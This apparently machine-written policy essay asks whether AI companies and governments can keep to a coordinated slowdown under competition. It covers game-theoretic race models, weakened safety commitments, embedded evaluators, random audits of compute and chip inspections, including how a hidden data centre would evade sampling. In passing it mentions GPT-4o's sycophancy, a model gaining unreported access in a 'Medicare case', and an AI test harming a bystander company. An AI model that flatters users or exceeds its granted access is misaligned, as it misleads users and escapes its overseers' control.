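A company that slows down alone faces the drawbacks described above while its rivals try to win its customers. If it expects those rivals to build equally dangerous systems anyway, it may also conclude that slowing down protects nobody. In the summer of 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a petition asking the US to support an international system for slowing AI development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that the signatories thought no company could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure".

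### A model of a race between developers

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models $n$ teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability $c$, drawn at random between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a level of safety $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest $c - s$ wins, so taking precautions lowers a team's chance of winning. The winner's system succeeds with probability $s$ and causes a disaster with probability $1-s$.

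Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at $1-e$, where $e$ is *enmity*. At $e = 0$ a team doesn't care who succeeds, and at $e = 1$ a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A large $\mu$ means skill matters much more than cutting corners.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount $\varepsilon$, its chance of winning rises by $\varepsilon/\mu$, and winning instead of losing to an equally careful rival is worth $se$. But the team already had a $1/n$ chance of winning, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk $\varepsilon$ of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

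$$\frac{se}{\mu} = \frac{1}{n} \;\Longrightarrow\; s = \frac{\mu}{en},$$

up to a maximum of 1. This is a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices from which no team gains by departing alone. With $e = 1$ and $\mu = 1$, two teams settle at a 50% chance of disaster, and five teams settle at 80%.

If every team knows every other team's capability, safety depends on the leader's advantage over the second team, $\Delta$. To overtake, the second team would have to be less safe than the leader by $\Delta$. It would then expect $s - \Delta$ from winning, compared with $(1-e)s$ from letting the leader win. Overtaking stops being worthwhile at

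$$s = \frac{\Delta}{e},$$

again up to 1, so a leader with twice the advantage can afford twice the safety.

The table applies the paper's formulas with $\mu = 2$ to give the probability of disaster.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, $e = 0.5$ | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, $e = 1$ | 0% | 33% | 42% |
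| 5 teams, $e = 0.5$ | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, $e = 1$ | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Danger falls when teams are less hostile or when skill matters more, and it usually falls when there are fewer teams. But when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal, adding teams can reduce the danger, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to beat many others. Surprisingly, teams are safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. When enmity is low and skill matters little, teams that know all the capabilities can be safer than teams that know only their own.

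Nobody has measured $\mu$ or $e$ for real companies, so the percentages show only the direction of each effect. The model also has a single race with a single winner, whereas real developers release one system after another and can respond to their rivals.

### When slowing becomes the better choice

A simpler example shows what it would take to change a company's decision. Two companies each choose whether to slow down or race. The first number in each cell is the company's payoff and the second is its rival's.

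| | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Company slows** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Company races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each company does better by racing whatever its rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival slows, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. Both companies therefore race and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both slowed. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Suppose a company that races is caught with probability $q$ and loses 2 if caught. Racing is then worth $4 - 2q$ against a slow rival and $1 - 2q$ against a fast one, so slowing is better in both cases if $q$ is more than one half. In this table, racing gains a company exactly 1 before the penalty, whatever its rival does, so a penalty $P$ makes slowing the better choice whenever $qP > 1$. With a penalty of 5, a 21% chance of detection would be enough.

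The table covers only one round, but companies compete repeatedly. Suppose they make this choice with every new model, and each company slows until the other races, then races from that point on. A company that races first gains 1 now but loses 2 in every later round. If another round follows with probability $p$, the expected number of later rounds is $p/(1-p)$, and slowing is the better choice when $p$ is more than one third. Under these assumptions, companies can sustain a slowdown without any outside penalty, provided that each can see what the other is doing. But this incentive disappears when the stakes are highest, because a company that expects its next model to put it permanently ahead does not expect later losses from racing.

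There are also more than two companies, and if a third keeps racing, the others gain less by slowing. Companies can slow partially, and they may disagree about the payoffs. The payoffs also exclude effects on the public, so the choice that is best for both companies may still expose the public to too much risk.

### Promises that companies weakened

Both OpenAI and Anthropic have changed their safety rules to account for competition. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its *Preparedness Framework* that lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

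Such a clause has a defensible purpose. A company that slows only while its rival does avoids the payoff of 0 for slowing alone, and a rival that expects this response has less to gain from racing. But OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival's safeguards are comparable. If two companies have such clauses and one misjudges the other, both may lower their standards even though neither intended to race.

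The Financial Times reported the same month that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days to evaluate new models, down from months. Testers had six months for GPT-4, while some had less than a week for a later model, o3. OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly through automation. Automated tests can save time without losing quality, but a few days is too short to observe harms that take weeks to appear. The automated tests of GPT-4o also missed its sycophancy that month.

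In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which had committed it to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This resembles Armstrong and colleagues' result that the leader in a race takes only as much care as its lead allows. The change also makes the promise to pause weakest in a close race, when their model predicts the most danger.

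In June, Anthropic called for a coordinated way to slow AI development. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic's pledge to slow down applied only if every rival did the same, so any one company could release all the others by refusing.

### Slowdowns that companies carried out

The pauses of August to November 2026 are evidence that companies can slow down despite competition. OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped valuable work though no law required it, and Anthropic did not make its November delay depend on what its rivals did. Nolan observed that the two companies seemed to be competing to show that they took safety more seriously, while trying not to slow down so much that they lost customers.

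These pauses only mildly tested whether a slowdown can last. Most were short, and the companies set the terms themselves. A company that promises to pause only until it is satisfied can hardly break that promise. OpenAI and Anthropic also both paused some training in the summer, after their own incidents, so neither paused while its closest competitor carried on entirely as before.

Both companies also kept releasing models. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay on slowing down, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 ten days before its shares began trading. Slowing the training of a future model costs a company little revenue in the current quarter, so this record is stronger evidence about pauses in development than about whether a company would keep a finished product off the market for long. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence on that point,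 although OpenAI had a replacement on sale within two months.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, called the summer pauses a good first step but asked for "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" (quoted by Nolan). He also thought serious preventative controls still seemed to be missing.

### What Google and Meta did meanwhile

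The heads of rival companies endorsed Amodei's first essay within hours of its publication on 12 September, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, was among them and wrote that the details needed work but "the direction is correct".

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon at the end of that month and then released three more models in the series: Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon. *给Gemini道歉，请自觉排队* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, dates Carbon to late October, Hydrogen to 12 November and Neon to 18 November. EconoTimes' *Google introduces three Gemini 4 models in November AI update* (2026) reports that Google counts all three among its November releases.

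These releases broke no commitment, because Hassabis had endorsed a direction without promising a date or a limit. They also don't show that Google caught up because its rivals paused. According to The Information's *Google Nears Release of Flagship Gemini 4 AI Model*, Hassabis had said in September that Gemini 4 was nearly ready, so Google must have done much of the work before then.

People can badly misjudge a company's lead in AI. In August, the research firm SemiAnalysis put Google's chance of regaining the top position at zero. Carbon then reached first place on Artificial Analysis's overall index, and SemiAnalysis apologized in November. A company that plans a pause to fit within its lead could find that the lead was much shorter than it thought.

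Meta rejected a coordinated slowdown. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said each company is responsible for making its own technology safe (ABC News, *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach*, 2026). He also said that companies could pause over safety concerns and that demand would push them to be safe (The Express Tribune, *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown*, 2026).

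In effect, Zuckerberg disputes the payoffs in the table. He argues that people won't use agents that fail to do what they ask, so "any lab that doesn't focus on alignment will fall behind" (Asianet Newsable, *META’s Zuckerberg, Wang Push Back On Calls To Slow AI Progress*). If he is right, a reckless company would lose customers and racing would not be worthwhile. He says Meta delayed its Muse model for several months to work on safety and security, and uses most of its computing power to serve people instead of pursuing recursive self-improvement. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, adds that companies face significant liability if their models cause harm.

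Customers punish faults that they notice and dislike, but they have little reason to leave over harm that they enjoy or that falls on someone else. Users in OpenAI's test preferred the flattering version of GPT-4o, and an OpenAI test harmed Hugging Face, which was a bystander. Yank-Jacobs (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg’s race to the bottom*, also doubts that Zuckerberg's record supports his argument, citing the harm that Meta's social networks did to teenagers and to politics in the 2010s. Those networks kept attracting users despite that harm.

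### What embedded evaluators may see

Companies can sustain a slowdown more easily if outsiders can tell when one of them breaks it. In October, Anthropic gave six employees of METR, an outside evaluator, company hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the terms. METR can't access customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question publicly without revealing the redacted content.

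Anthropic plans three tiers of access for evaluators, with METR in the highest. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is in the lowest tier, where evaluators conduct narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information than those in the lowest and can publish without approval, subject to redactions.

On 5 October, weeks after their leaders had publicly promised evaluators independence, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control over evaluators' reports, according to two people familiar with the talks (The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*). Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. Both companies worry that evaluators could carry trade secrets to rivals.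 One proposed remedy would bar evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time, which would also make it harder to compare the companies' conduct.

Anthropic is giving six independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks, but six people can't read everything. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs calls six evaluators a pilot and notes that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security welcomes the arrangement as exactly the oversight people have asked for.

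Random checks could make a small team more effective. Suppose that evaluators examine a random 5% of a company's computing jobs and can recognize any that break Anthropic's 14-day rule. If the company runs $k$ forbidden jobs, the chance of catching at least one is

$$1 - 0.95^k.$$

One forbidden job on each of the 14 days would give a 51% chance of detection, just over the 50% that the table requires. A single forbidden job would give only a 5% chance. Both figures assume that the evaluators have a complete record of the jobs.

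An evaluator who catches a violation can make it public but can't fine the company, so any penalty depends on how customers, staff, investors and governments react. The company also chooses its evaluators, who may hesitate to criticize it if they want to keep their access.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, news about a rival's capability increases the danger, so publishing how fast Anthropic is improving could encourage others to speed up. But companies need evidence that their rivals are keeping their precautions in order to trust an agreement. Evaluators could publish whether a company kept to its slowdown and withhold technical details of its progress, though the public would then have less evidence about the risk.

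### Shared limits and the law

Evaluators need a definition of racing before they can detect it. A shared threshold would give every company the same definition, but Tech Trenches points out that the proposals OpenAI published on 30 November include no number, timeline or enforcement body. Companies may also have legal trouble agreeing on a threshold by themselves, since competition law restricts deals between rivals to hold back products. Anthropic has asked for a "lawful" and verifiable mechanism for coordinated pacing.

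A law could set the limit and penalize companies that exceed it. In the previous section's example, a three-month lead was worth about $1.7 billion. If racing secured that lead and had a 50% chance of being detected, the penalty would have to exceed $3.4 billion to deter it. With a 10% chance, the penalty would have to exceed $17 billion, so weak monitoring can make even a very large fine ineffective.

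Amodei wants such a law for companies at or near the frontier. According to Mynavi News, his proposal would require companies to assess risks when they start training a new frontier model or using it internally, and before they release it. A government agency or licensed third party would test the models, and the authorities could block training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable. A full licensing system would make developers wait for permission, but if the authorities can only block a model, it goes ahead whenever they are too slow or short-staffed to object.

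Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes the further conditions that states should be free to pass stricter laws in most areas and that a compliant company should still be liable for harm it causes through carelessness. He agrees with both. He considers liability vital but not enough by itself, because a company's incentives don't match the public's.

### Reputation as a reason to slow

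Besides the law, Amodei relies on a "Race to the Top", in which one company adopts a responsible practice and others copy it to attract staff and customers. When a recruit joins Anthropic because of such a practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that after a few recruits do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

His account is plausible, but he gives no figures to support it. It fits events in September, when OpenAI said that evaluators should have editorial independence, days after Amodei said that they should be able to publish without editorial control. The later dispute over what evaluators could publish shows that a company can copy a promise before settling its terms.

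Amodei admits that leading gives a company more influence but also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety, and thinks its safety standards are still far too low to make this worthwhile. He also suspects that some job candidates overstate how much a practice matters to them to seem a good fit.

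Reputation works best for practices that outsiders can see. A company that announces a 14-day wait gets the same credit whether or not its staff observe it, unless someone checks.

### The charge of self-interest

Some critics think AI companies call for a slowdown because it benefits them. In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Albergotti (2025) reported the attack in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* but judged Clark and Amodei sincere. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa doubted that Anthropic's June call for a slowdown was genuine and thought Amodei wanted to continue at full speed. In September, Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without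 waiting for the government, a challenge that Anthropic partly met with its delay in November.

Tech Trenches gives the most detailed case. It notes that Anthropic's warnings in 2026 each came close to a product launch or a financing event, though it acknowledges that it can't prove anyone timed them. This is weak evidence of deliberate timing, because if a company has such an event every 30 days and "close" means within ten days on either side, 70% of dates are close to one.

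A stronger complaint is that outsiders can't check when Anthropic meant to start pretraining. A sincere company could remove much of this doubt by letting an evaluator confirm the planned date in advance.

Rules can also favor large companies. Anthropic had just raised $81.3 billion in the largest stock market listing in history, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). If testing and evaluators cost a developer $50 million a year, that would be less than 0.1% of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate, but half the budget of a start-up with $100 million to spend. Amodei's law would exempt companies far from the frontier, so a challenger would start paying just as it began to compete. Lawmakers could reduce large companies' advantage by charging fees in proportion to revenue and having a public body pay the evaluators.

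Anthropic has also asked for less in private than in public. Tech Trenches describes a 37-page draft bill that the company was promoting in Congress in October. Under the bill, only the Commerce Department could have asked a judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The bill would also have overridden some state safety rules, though an Anthropic policy lead soon said the company would revise that part. The proposals in Amodei's November essay are considerably stricter. A rule that benefits Anthropic could still protect the public, so lawmakers should judge a bill on what it requires and how it can be enforced.

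### Why stock-market trading halts last

US stock markets have had a compulsory slowdown since 1988, the year after a crash. If the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, every US stock exchange stops trading for 15 minutes. A fall of 13% brings a second 15-minute halt, and a fall of 20% closes the markets for the day. The 15-minute halts don't apply in the last 35 minutes of normal trading. The exchanges stopped trading four times in March 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, and reopened each time under the same rules.

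During a market-wide trading halt, no exchange loses business to another, because the rule stops them all at once. When a single exchange slows down, trading can continue elsewhere. On 6 May 2010, when US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes, the New York Stock Exchange slowed electronic trading in some falling shares under its own rules, while other exchanges kept trading them. The next month, the Securities and Exchange Commission approved halts in individual shares that applied to every exchange.

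Trading halts also have a public trigger, and the shorter ones end automatically. Nobody has to decide during a panic whether the situation is bad enough, and no company can extend or shorten the halt. AI developers have no comparable trigger. They hold most of the evidence about their models' capabilities, and they can continue training in private, whereas an exchange can't trade in secret. A 15-minute halt also costs far less than a 90-day wait, so exchanges have less reason to resist it.

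A rule that binds everyone can still fail if it is poorly designed. In January 2016, China introduced a system that halted stock trading when the market fell by 5% and again at 7%. The market reached both limits on two of the first four trading days, and regulators then suspended the system. Many observers thought that traders had rushed to sell before a halt could stop them. AI developers could respond similarly to a capability threshold or a new law, by rushing to finish a large training run before the limit applied. Lawmakers could discourage this by making the rule cover models already in training.

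## Whether slowdowns last under rivalry between states

A law can bind every developer in one country, as trading halts bind every US stock exchange, but not developers abroad. If the United States slows down and China doesn't, the lead may pass to a country that is less careful or would use powerful AI in ways Americans fear. Amodei gives this as one reason for rejecting a full pause, and writes in his November essay that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". A reader on the AI Futures Project's blog went further, arguing that the more dangerous AI is, the more important it is that the West wins.

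A small calculation shows what the argument depends on. Suppose a country that keeps its pace faces a probability $r$ of catastrophe. Slowing down would lower this to $r'$, but with probability $q$ the rival would overtake it. The chance of a catastrophe, or of something the country considers equally bad, would then be $b$. If $b$ is larger than $r'$, slowing down is safer when

$$(1-q)\,r' + q\,b < r \;\Longrightarrow\; q < \frac{r - r'}{b - r'}.$$

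Suppose slowing down cuts a country's risk of catastrophe from 20% to 10%. If a rival's victory carries a risk $b$ of 50%, the country should slow down as long as its chance of being overtaken is below 25%. If it considers a rival's victory as bad as a catastrophe, the limit falls to 11%. But if the rival would be no more dangerous than the country itself at full speed, so that $b$ is also 20%, slowing down is safer unless the rival is certain to overtake. Whether to slow down therefore depends on how large the country's lead is and how the rival would behave.

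### How much delay the lead allows

President Trump said on 26 September 2026 that the US was ahead of China "by at least a year, maybe a year and a half", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. That is longer than Amodei's 6 to 12 months. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts the lead at one to two years, on the grounds that the US has about ten times as much computing power. But computing power is an indirect measure of the lead, because methods and stolen secrets spread between countries.

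Trump cited the lead as a reason not to slow down, although a larger lead makes a slowdown safer. In the earlier example, a developer that waited 90 days after each model fell behind by 47 days a year. At that rate, a 6-month lead would last almost four years and an 18-month lead more than eleven.

A longer slowdown is harder to fit within the lead. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei believes that gaining "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. Even if the lead is at the top of his range, a one-year slowdown would use up all of it, and a two-year slowdown would last twice as long as the lead. For his plan to work, the US would have to extend its lead or China would have to slow down too.

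Amodei supports talks on safety as well as restrictions on selling advanced chips to China and better protection against model theft. The US government has continued to tighten the chip restrictions. On 16 November, it acted to stop Chinese companies from using advanced US chips through data centers in other countries, according to CNA's *APEC focuses on safe, responsible AI use, China's ex-UN envoy says*. The most advanced Nvidia processor that Chinese buyers can get under license is the H200. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says they have ordered few of them because China is trying to build its own chips, TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports. Bessent thinks China is many years behind in chipmaking. Restrictions can therefore gain time now, but they also give China a reason to develop chips that the US can't withhold.

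### Whether China would race regardless

An Astral Codex Ten essay describes China's strategy as "fast follow". China accepts a lag of a year or two in its models and tries to win by putting AI to use sooner in factories, robots and weapons. It adds that Chinese leaders don't really believe in recursive self-improvement or superintelligence. If so, an American slowdown would let China narrow the gap but would not prompt China to rush to build superintelligence. Chinese developers would also have fewer new US methods to copy. But outsiders can easily misjudge what a government believes, and Chinese leaders could change their minds if an American company showed that a model could build its own successor.

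Public statements from China support cooperation on safety but not a slowdown on American terms, and none of those cited here commits China to a particular pace. After Amodei's first essay, the state-run Global Times accused him of trying to hold back China through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies" (quoted in Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). On 16 November, when asked about an agreement on AI supply chains between the US and nine other countries, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that AI belongs to all humanity and that countries should not form closed, exclusive groups (曾, *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*, 2026). Three days later, President Xi Jinping told Trump that their countries should work together to keep AI under human control, according to the Xinhua account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

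At least one Chinese developer has promised to hold back under some conditions. In May 2024, Zhipu AI, which makes the GLM models, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul alongside OpenAI, Anthropic and others. The signatories agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below certain thresholds. Each company sets its own thresholds, so Zhipu's promise is no stronger than those of its American rivals.

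China also restricts public releases. Since August 2023, it has required providers of many public chatbots to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. The rules mainly cover political content and would not stop a company from using a dangerous model internally. Still, they show that the Chinese government can delay a product when it wants to, which makes it harder to assume that China would race regardless of what the US did.

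### Europe's delay of human oversight

The EU's AI Act was due to require human oversight of high-risk AI from August 2026 for uses such as hiring and credit, and from August 2027 for AI built into regulated products. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and lawmakers later settled on December 2027 for the first group and August 2028 for the second.

The Commission's main reason was that standards bodies had not finished the technical standards companies would use to comply, and some countries had not appointed the authorities that would enforce the rules. International competition also played a part. Mario Draghi, who had urged Europe in a 2024 report for the Commission to close its innovation gap with the US and China, called in September 2025 for a pause in the high-risk rules. Executives of more than 40 European companies had asked for a two-year delay in July 2025.

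Unfinished standards are a good reason for some delay, since a company can't easily prepare for requirements that nobody has written. Rivalry is a weaker reason, because software that ranks job applicants contributes little to the race for the most capable model, and having a person check its decisions would not give China the lead. The delay leaves people without this protection for another 16 months in uses such as hiring and 12 months in regulated products, though Article 22 of the GDPR still covers some fully automated decisions.

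### A dispute over limits on military AI

In early 2026, the US Department of Defense demanded that Anthropic let the military use its models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. It argued that current models were not reliable enough to attack people without human control. The Pentagon replied that the law already governs what the military may do and that a supplier should not add its own limits.

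On 27 February, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage US systems. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon and said it contained similar limits.

Anthropic sued in March. A federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the measures on 26 March, but on 8 April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a designation that the Pentagon had made under a separate law. By then, neither court had made a final ruling on whether the government could punish the company for its restrictions.

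The dispute shows how a government can put pressure on an autonomy cap. An ordinary customer who dislikes a cap can choose another supplier, but the US government also tried to stop its other contractors from working with Anthropic. As a remedy, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes making autonomous weapons, and any systems that direct them, answerable to courts, legislation and senior commanders. The limit would then be set in law and would not depend on a supplier's contract.

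Governments have found it easier to agree on a narrow limit. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people must keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement had no inspections, but neither country gave up much. Keeping people in control of launches doesn't slow a country's research or industry, so a country would gain less from cheating than it would under a limit on AI training.

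After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions and that AI should not act autonomously in major operations. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that China's account of the meeting mentions human control of AI but no limits on military systems. It also asks whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. If approving the operation is enough, a weapon could still choose its own targets, which Anthropic had refused to allow. TechRadar reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

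### The employees' letter and the White House Accord

*Pacing the Frontier*, the employees' letter of 28 July, asked only for help in developing the "technical and governance tools" to slow the automation of AI research if that became necessary, not for any company to slow down at once. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) lists Amodei, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, among the signatories. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signatories, said they wanted to be able to slow down later but didn't want a pause.

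That makes the letter easier to defend against the argument from rivalry, since preparing to slow down gives up almost none of the lead. Similarly, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, a US policy organization, recommend steps that would do little harm if the danger turned out to be exaggerated. They also warn that slowing AI could delay large benefits, including cures for diseases.

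Trump rejected a slowdown in September, telling reporters the US was "not going to be putting on brakes". Yet his administration had already made OpenAI limit the release of GPT-5.6, and its export controls had kept Anthropic's flagship models off the market for several weeks, as Nolan reports. The government was willing to hold back products it considered security risks, but not to limit how fast companies develop new ones.

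Three days after his remark, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (his preferred name for AI). The Associated Press and Forbes reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. An auditor could report that a company had broken its own safety rules, but the accord's measures would not by themselves make anyone train or release models more slowly.

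### Proposals in Congress after the elections

After November's congressional elections, Lotz wrote that the balance of power in Washington would soon shift and that calls for restrictions were growing. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently ban superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Casar contrasted the bill with Amodei's proposals, writing that blog posts are nice but laws are better.

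The argument from rivalry is strongest against a permanent ban, because if the US alone adopted one, any country that kept working would eventually overtake it. Supporters can reply that a system nobody can control would be just as dangerous if the US built it, so reaching superintelligence first would give no protection. In the formula, this means that $b$ is no higher than $r$.

Amodei's earlier proposal in *Policy on the AI Exponential* is closer to aircraft regulation. Models trained with more than a set amount of computing power would have to undergo outside tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that worsens the other dangers. The government could block a model only over these dangers, with protections against political favoritism. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that Amodei's November plan says nothing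 about how to control the officials with this power (Freedom Bunker). The Pentagon dispute gives his objection some weight, since a government that punishes a company for limits on its models might also misuse the power to block models.

Congress may also act too slowly. A reader on the AI Futures Project's blog estimated that an enforceable rule would take four to six years, because an agency would still have to write detailed regulations after the law passed. At three model generations a year, developers would produce at least a dozen in that time. Another reader replied that Congress has passed emergency laws within days, as it did after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Lawmakers could shorten the wait by drafting a bill now, but if they pass it only after a catastrophe, it will come too late to prevent that catastrophe.

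The president might try to act without Congress, but the first reader doubted that existing law allows it. The Defense Production Act, for instance, helps the government get factories to produce more, and the reader thought courts would resist its use to make data centers do less.

### What the US and China have agreed to discuss

At their September summit in Washington, Trump and Xi agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

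An incident channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* cites the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who asks how either government would convince the other that an intrusion by AI agents was not a deliberate attack. In the Medicare case, 83 days passed before OpenAI told the Australian government about its model's access. If an American model had entered a Chinese power grid, China might have retaliated long before then. The channel would help only if companies first told their own government and both countries agreed on what counts as an incident.

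The leaders' meeting in Shenzhen produced little detail. Trump told NBC that he and Xi both thought some minimal safeguards would be good. When the interviewer asked what the safeguards would involve, Trump said they "didn't get into definitions", according to a Reuters report cited in *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*. The two governments had scheduled a separate session of the AI dialogue for 27 November, according to 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. It is unclear whether that session took place or what it produced.

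Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him more willing to talk, but considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" (The Straits Times). Testing methods and incident reports are easier to share because neither country has to slow down. Sharing them could also help officials learn whom to contact and agree on how to measure a model's capability, both of which a later agreement would need.

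### How each side could check the other

Under a mutual slowdown, each country would worry that the other was continuing in secret. Very large training runs would be the easiest to detect because they need many chips in one place. A data center with 100,000 chips that each need 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, uses 140 megawatts, as much as more than 100,000 American homes. Satellites can spot the buildings, power lines and cooling equipment, but they can't show whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

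Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check this in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were working on, and developers would keep records of their training. Inspectors would test whether the recorded training could have produced the snapshots. Governments would also track chips from the factory, so that nobody could collect a large number in secret.

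Inspectors could examine a random sample of chips instead of every one. Suppose a country declares a million chips and uses 20,000 of them for a forbidden run. If inspectors examine 150 at random and can tell what each has been doing, they have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 20,000. But if the 20,000 chips are in an undeclared building, inspectors won't find them by examining declared chips, however many they examine. The building would need only 28 megawatts, which makes it harder to tell apart from an ordinary data center.

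| What a country would need to know | How it could find out | What exists |
|---|---|---|
| How many advanced chips its rival has | Factory records and checks of serial numbers | US export licenses, which miss smuggled chips and those China makes itself |
| Where the large data centers are | Satellite images and estimates of power use | Satellites on both sides |
| What the chips are doing | Snapshots, training records and inspections | Research proposals |
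| Whether staff use a new model to build its successor | Evaluators with access to internal records | Voluntary access at Anthropic, but not for a foreign government |

The waits that Amodei proposes would be especially hard to verify. A developer could obey a limit on new training runs while its staff used a forbidden model to design the next model, and outsiders monitoring its chips would see no difference. Evaluators with internal access could notice, but commenters on the AI Futures Project's blog pointed out that a company can withdraw voluntary access as soon as it becomes inconvenient. Inspectors from a rival country would need a treaty that gave them a legal right to enter, similar to the right bank examiners have.

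Such inspections have a precedent in the On-Site Inspection Agency, which the US set up in 1988 to inspect sites under a missile treaty with the Soviet Union. One reader pointed out that this followed decades of negotiation about weapons whose effects everyone already understood. Missile inspectors could also count objects without learning how to build them, whereas the records of a training run may contain the methods that give a developer its lead. Shavit proposes limiting this exposure by letting developers keep their models and data on their own premises during most checks.

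### Why open-weight models limit any agreement

Chip controls and inspections can restrict new training, but they can't recall a model whose weights are already public. Retraining such a model to remove a safeguard also takes far fewer chips than building it did. Even if the US and China had agreed to stop training new models on the day GLM-5.3 became public, its ability to exploit software flaws would still have spread.

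Published weights can help with part of verification, because American researchers can test a Chinese open-weight model themselves and estimate the lead better than they could from a politician's claim. They still can't test the models its developer hasn't released, which an agreement would also have to cover.

The United States and China would therefore need to agree on when a developer may publish weights, including which harms it must test for first. Such a rule would restrict China's leading developers, many of which compete by publishing their models, more than the American companies that mainly sell access to theirs. China could reasonably ask for something in return, such as looser chip restrictions, but that would shrink the lead that makes Americans willing to slow down.
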